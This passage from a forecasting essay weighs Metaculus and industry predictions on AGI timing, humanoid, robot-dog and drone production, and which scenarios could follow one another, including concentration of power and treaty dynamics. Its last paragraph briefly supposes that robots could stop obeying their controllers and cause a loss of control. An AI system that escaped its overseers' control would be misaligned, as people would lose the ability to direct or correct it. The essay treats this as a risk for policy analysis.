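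The date for building a house is the most relevant to the lag. It is 28 months after April 2030, when Metaculus forecasters expect AGI. If both dates were right, the period in which AI directs human workers would be short. It could be longer than the gap suggests, though, because the AGI question requires some robotic skill, and being able to build one house is not the same as automating the construction industry. Expert surveys suggest much slower change, putting full automation of labour 69 years after machines can beat people at every task. But those answers predate the general-purpose models that control robots, and they depended heavily on how the questions were worded, so the Metaculus gap is probably closer to what informed people would say now.

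Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 at 45% in October 2025 and 74% by July 2026 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot …*). Unitree already sells a small humanoid for less, so price isn't the hard part. The forecasters seem to have become more confident that robots will be able to learn this way.

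Predictions of how many humanoids people will buy differ widely. In October 2025, the 23 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for housework alone before 2031. IDC's forecast of just over 510,000 shipments in 2030 implies about 1.1 million humanoids for all purposes between 2026 and 2030. Reaching the housework figure would take something like the sudden jump in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine.

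The study also estimates production of other robots, again assuming a jump in demand at the end of 2027. It estimates that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 2 to 5 million robot dogs a year, with 8 to 15 million as the central estimate, and 100 to 200 million drones. That is at least 30 drones for every humanoid in the study's cautious range. If these estimates are right, governments could have huge numbers of machines for watching and fighting people well before there are enough robots to cook and clean for the public.

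### Which scenarios can follow one another

A period of AI-directed human labour could come before any of the other outcomes, and might bring some of them closer. The quickest way to get more robots is to have people build the first factories, so AI that makes builders and machinists more productive would shorten the time it depends on them. A shortage of physical labour and a rapid build-out of robots can't coexist in one industry, but they can in different parts of an economy. For example, driverless taxis could be common in one city while an AI guides a plumber through a repair in the next.

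Robots that need months of local trials in each new place can't spread across a continent in a year, which makes a sudden worldwide build-out difficult. Control could still become concentrated, because one company could add cities slowly and end up running most of the world's robots, especially if its experience in each city made the next one easier.

A treaty that binds the largest economies rules out a race between them while it lasts. If it broke down, the race that followed could be faster than one without a treaty, because AI and robot designs would have kept improving while the treaty held back factories. A treaty could also lead to rule by a few if the governments that enforced it kept the best robots for themselves.

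Rapid growth controlled by a few people could still lead to shared abundance if those people chose to share or a later government forced them to. It could also lead to loss of control if the robots stopped obeying them. The longer a small group stays in command without needing anyone else's help, the less other people can influence the outcome. Ownership and inspection rules are therefore much easier to pass while robots still need human workers to build and repair them.
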